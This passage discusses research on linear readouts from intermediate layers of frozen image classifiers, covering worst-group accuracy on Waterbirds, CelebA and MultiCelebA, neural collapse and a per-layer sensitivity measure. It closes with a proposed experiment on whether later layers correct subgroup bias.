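Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, froze networks that others had trained and fitted a linear readout at each layer, using only the original training photographs. A readout on an earlier layer often did better on rare subgroups than one on the last hidden layer, which we would not expect if later layers corrected an earlier layer's bias towards common subgroups. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. MultiCelebA is a version of CelebA with several misleading cues.

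| Test | Readout on the last hidden layer | Readout on the best earlier layer |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 79.4 | 87.1 |
| CelebA | 56.0 | 82.0 |
| MultiCelebA | 20.8 | 46.0 |

They chose the best layer on one set of photographs and measured its accuracy on another, so the gains don't come just from picking the luckiest of several scores. But choosing the layer requires photographs from the new conditions, with subgroup labels. The best layer also varied by dataset. It was the second-to-last hidden layer on Waterbirds, but earlier layers did better on CelebA.

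A readout from the last hidden layer can do worse even when the layer still holds the information. When Uselis and Oh also fitted readouts on photographs from the new conditions, the last two hidden layers of the Waterbirds network were almost equal, at 94.0 and 93.9 per cent. The last one still separated the birds well, whatever the background. Fitting a readout only to the original training photographs didn't give the right direction, perhaps because the background also separated nearly all of those photographs. On MultiCelebA, an earlier layer kept an advantage of 6.3 points even with the better readouts, so the last hidden layer had made some useful information harder to extract.

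These measurements also suggest that some of the difference between subgroups survives in the last hidden layer. In trained networks, that layer's activations for examples of the same class tend to converge on a single point, which is called neural collapse. If the collapse were complete, a Persian and a tiger cat would have identical activations, and no readout could tell them apart. Uselis and Oh suggest that neural collapse is one reason why features from the last layer transfer badly. But the high accuracy of the balanced Waterbirds readout would be hard to explain if the activations for new pictures had collapsed onto the network's own, often wrong, answers. GoogLeNet's separate concepts for blue jays and other jays are another sign that late layers can keep subgroups apart.

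To find out why the last hidden layer did worse, Uselis and Oh compared photographs within one subgroup, such as blond men. For each layer they calculated

sensitivity = | 1 − (average squared distance from training to test photographs) / (average squared distance between training photographs) |

If the average squared distance between training photographs of blond men is 10, and the average from those photographs to new ones is 15, the sensitivity is 0.5. A sensitivity of zero means that new photographs are as close to the training photographs as the training photographs are to one another. In CelebA and MultiCelebA, the sensitivity for small subgroups was clearly higher in the last hidden layer than in the middle layers.

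The last layers may have moved the training photographs of blond men to the right place one by one, without learning a rule that also worked for new blond men. Uselis and Oh also suspect that the network memorised examples from the minority groups. If so, memorising these rare examples would have brought little of the benefit that Feldman and Zhang's theory allows for. This explanation is consistent with Stephenson and colleagues' account of the late layers, though the distances alone can't identify which weights are responsible.

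### Correction without retraining

None of these experiments shows a later layer undoing an earlier layer's overfitting to a subgroup while the weights stay fixed. Santurkar, Kirichenko, Lee and their colleagues repaired failures by using labelled photographs from the new conditions to change the weights. Uselis and Oh kept the network's weights fixed but improved its answers by skipping its later layers.

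A direct test could start with a network trained on many short-haired cats and a few Persians. The researcher would fit readouts at every layer, using equal numbers of both, and count the errors that later readouts correct and introduce for each type of cat. Suppose that between layers 4 and 8 the readouts correct errors on 30 of 100 new Persians and introduce errors on 2, but correct errors on only 3 of 100 short-haired cats and introduce errors on 2. The later layers would then be helping Persians in particular, though they might still be adding evidence from ears that they would have added anyway.

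To rule that out, the researcher would strengthen the early layer's evidence against "cat" in photographs of Persians and measure whether the later layers counteract it more strongly. The same change in photographs of dogs would serve as a control. Evidence against "cat" is correct for a dog, so a layer that corrects mistakes should leave it unchanged, whereas a layer that dampens whatever the previous layer added would reduce it as much as it does for Persians.
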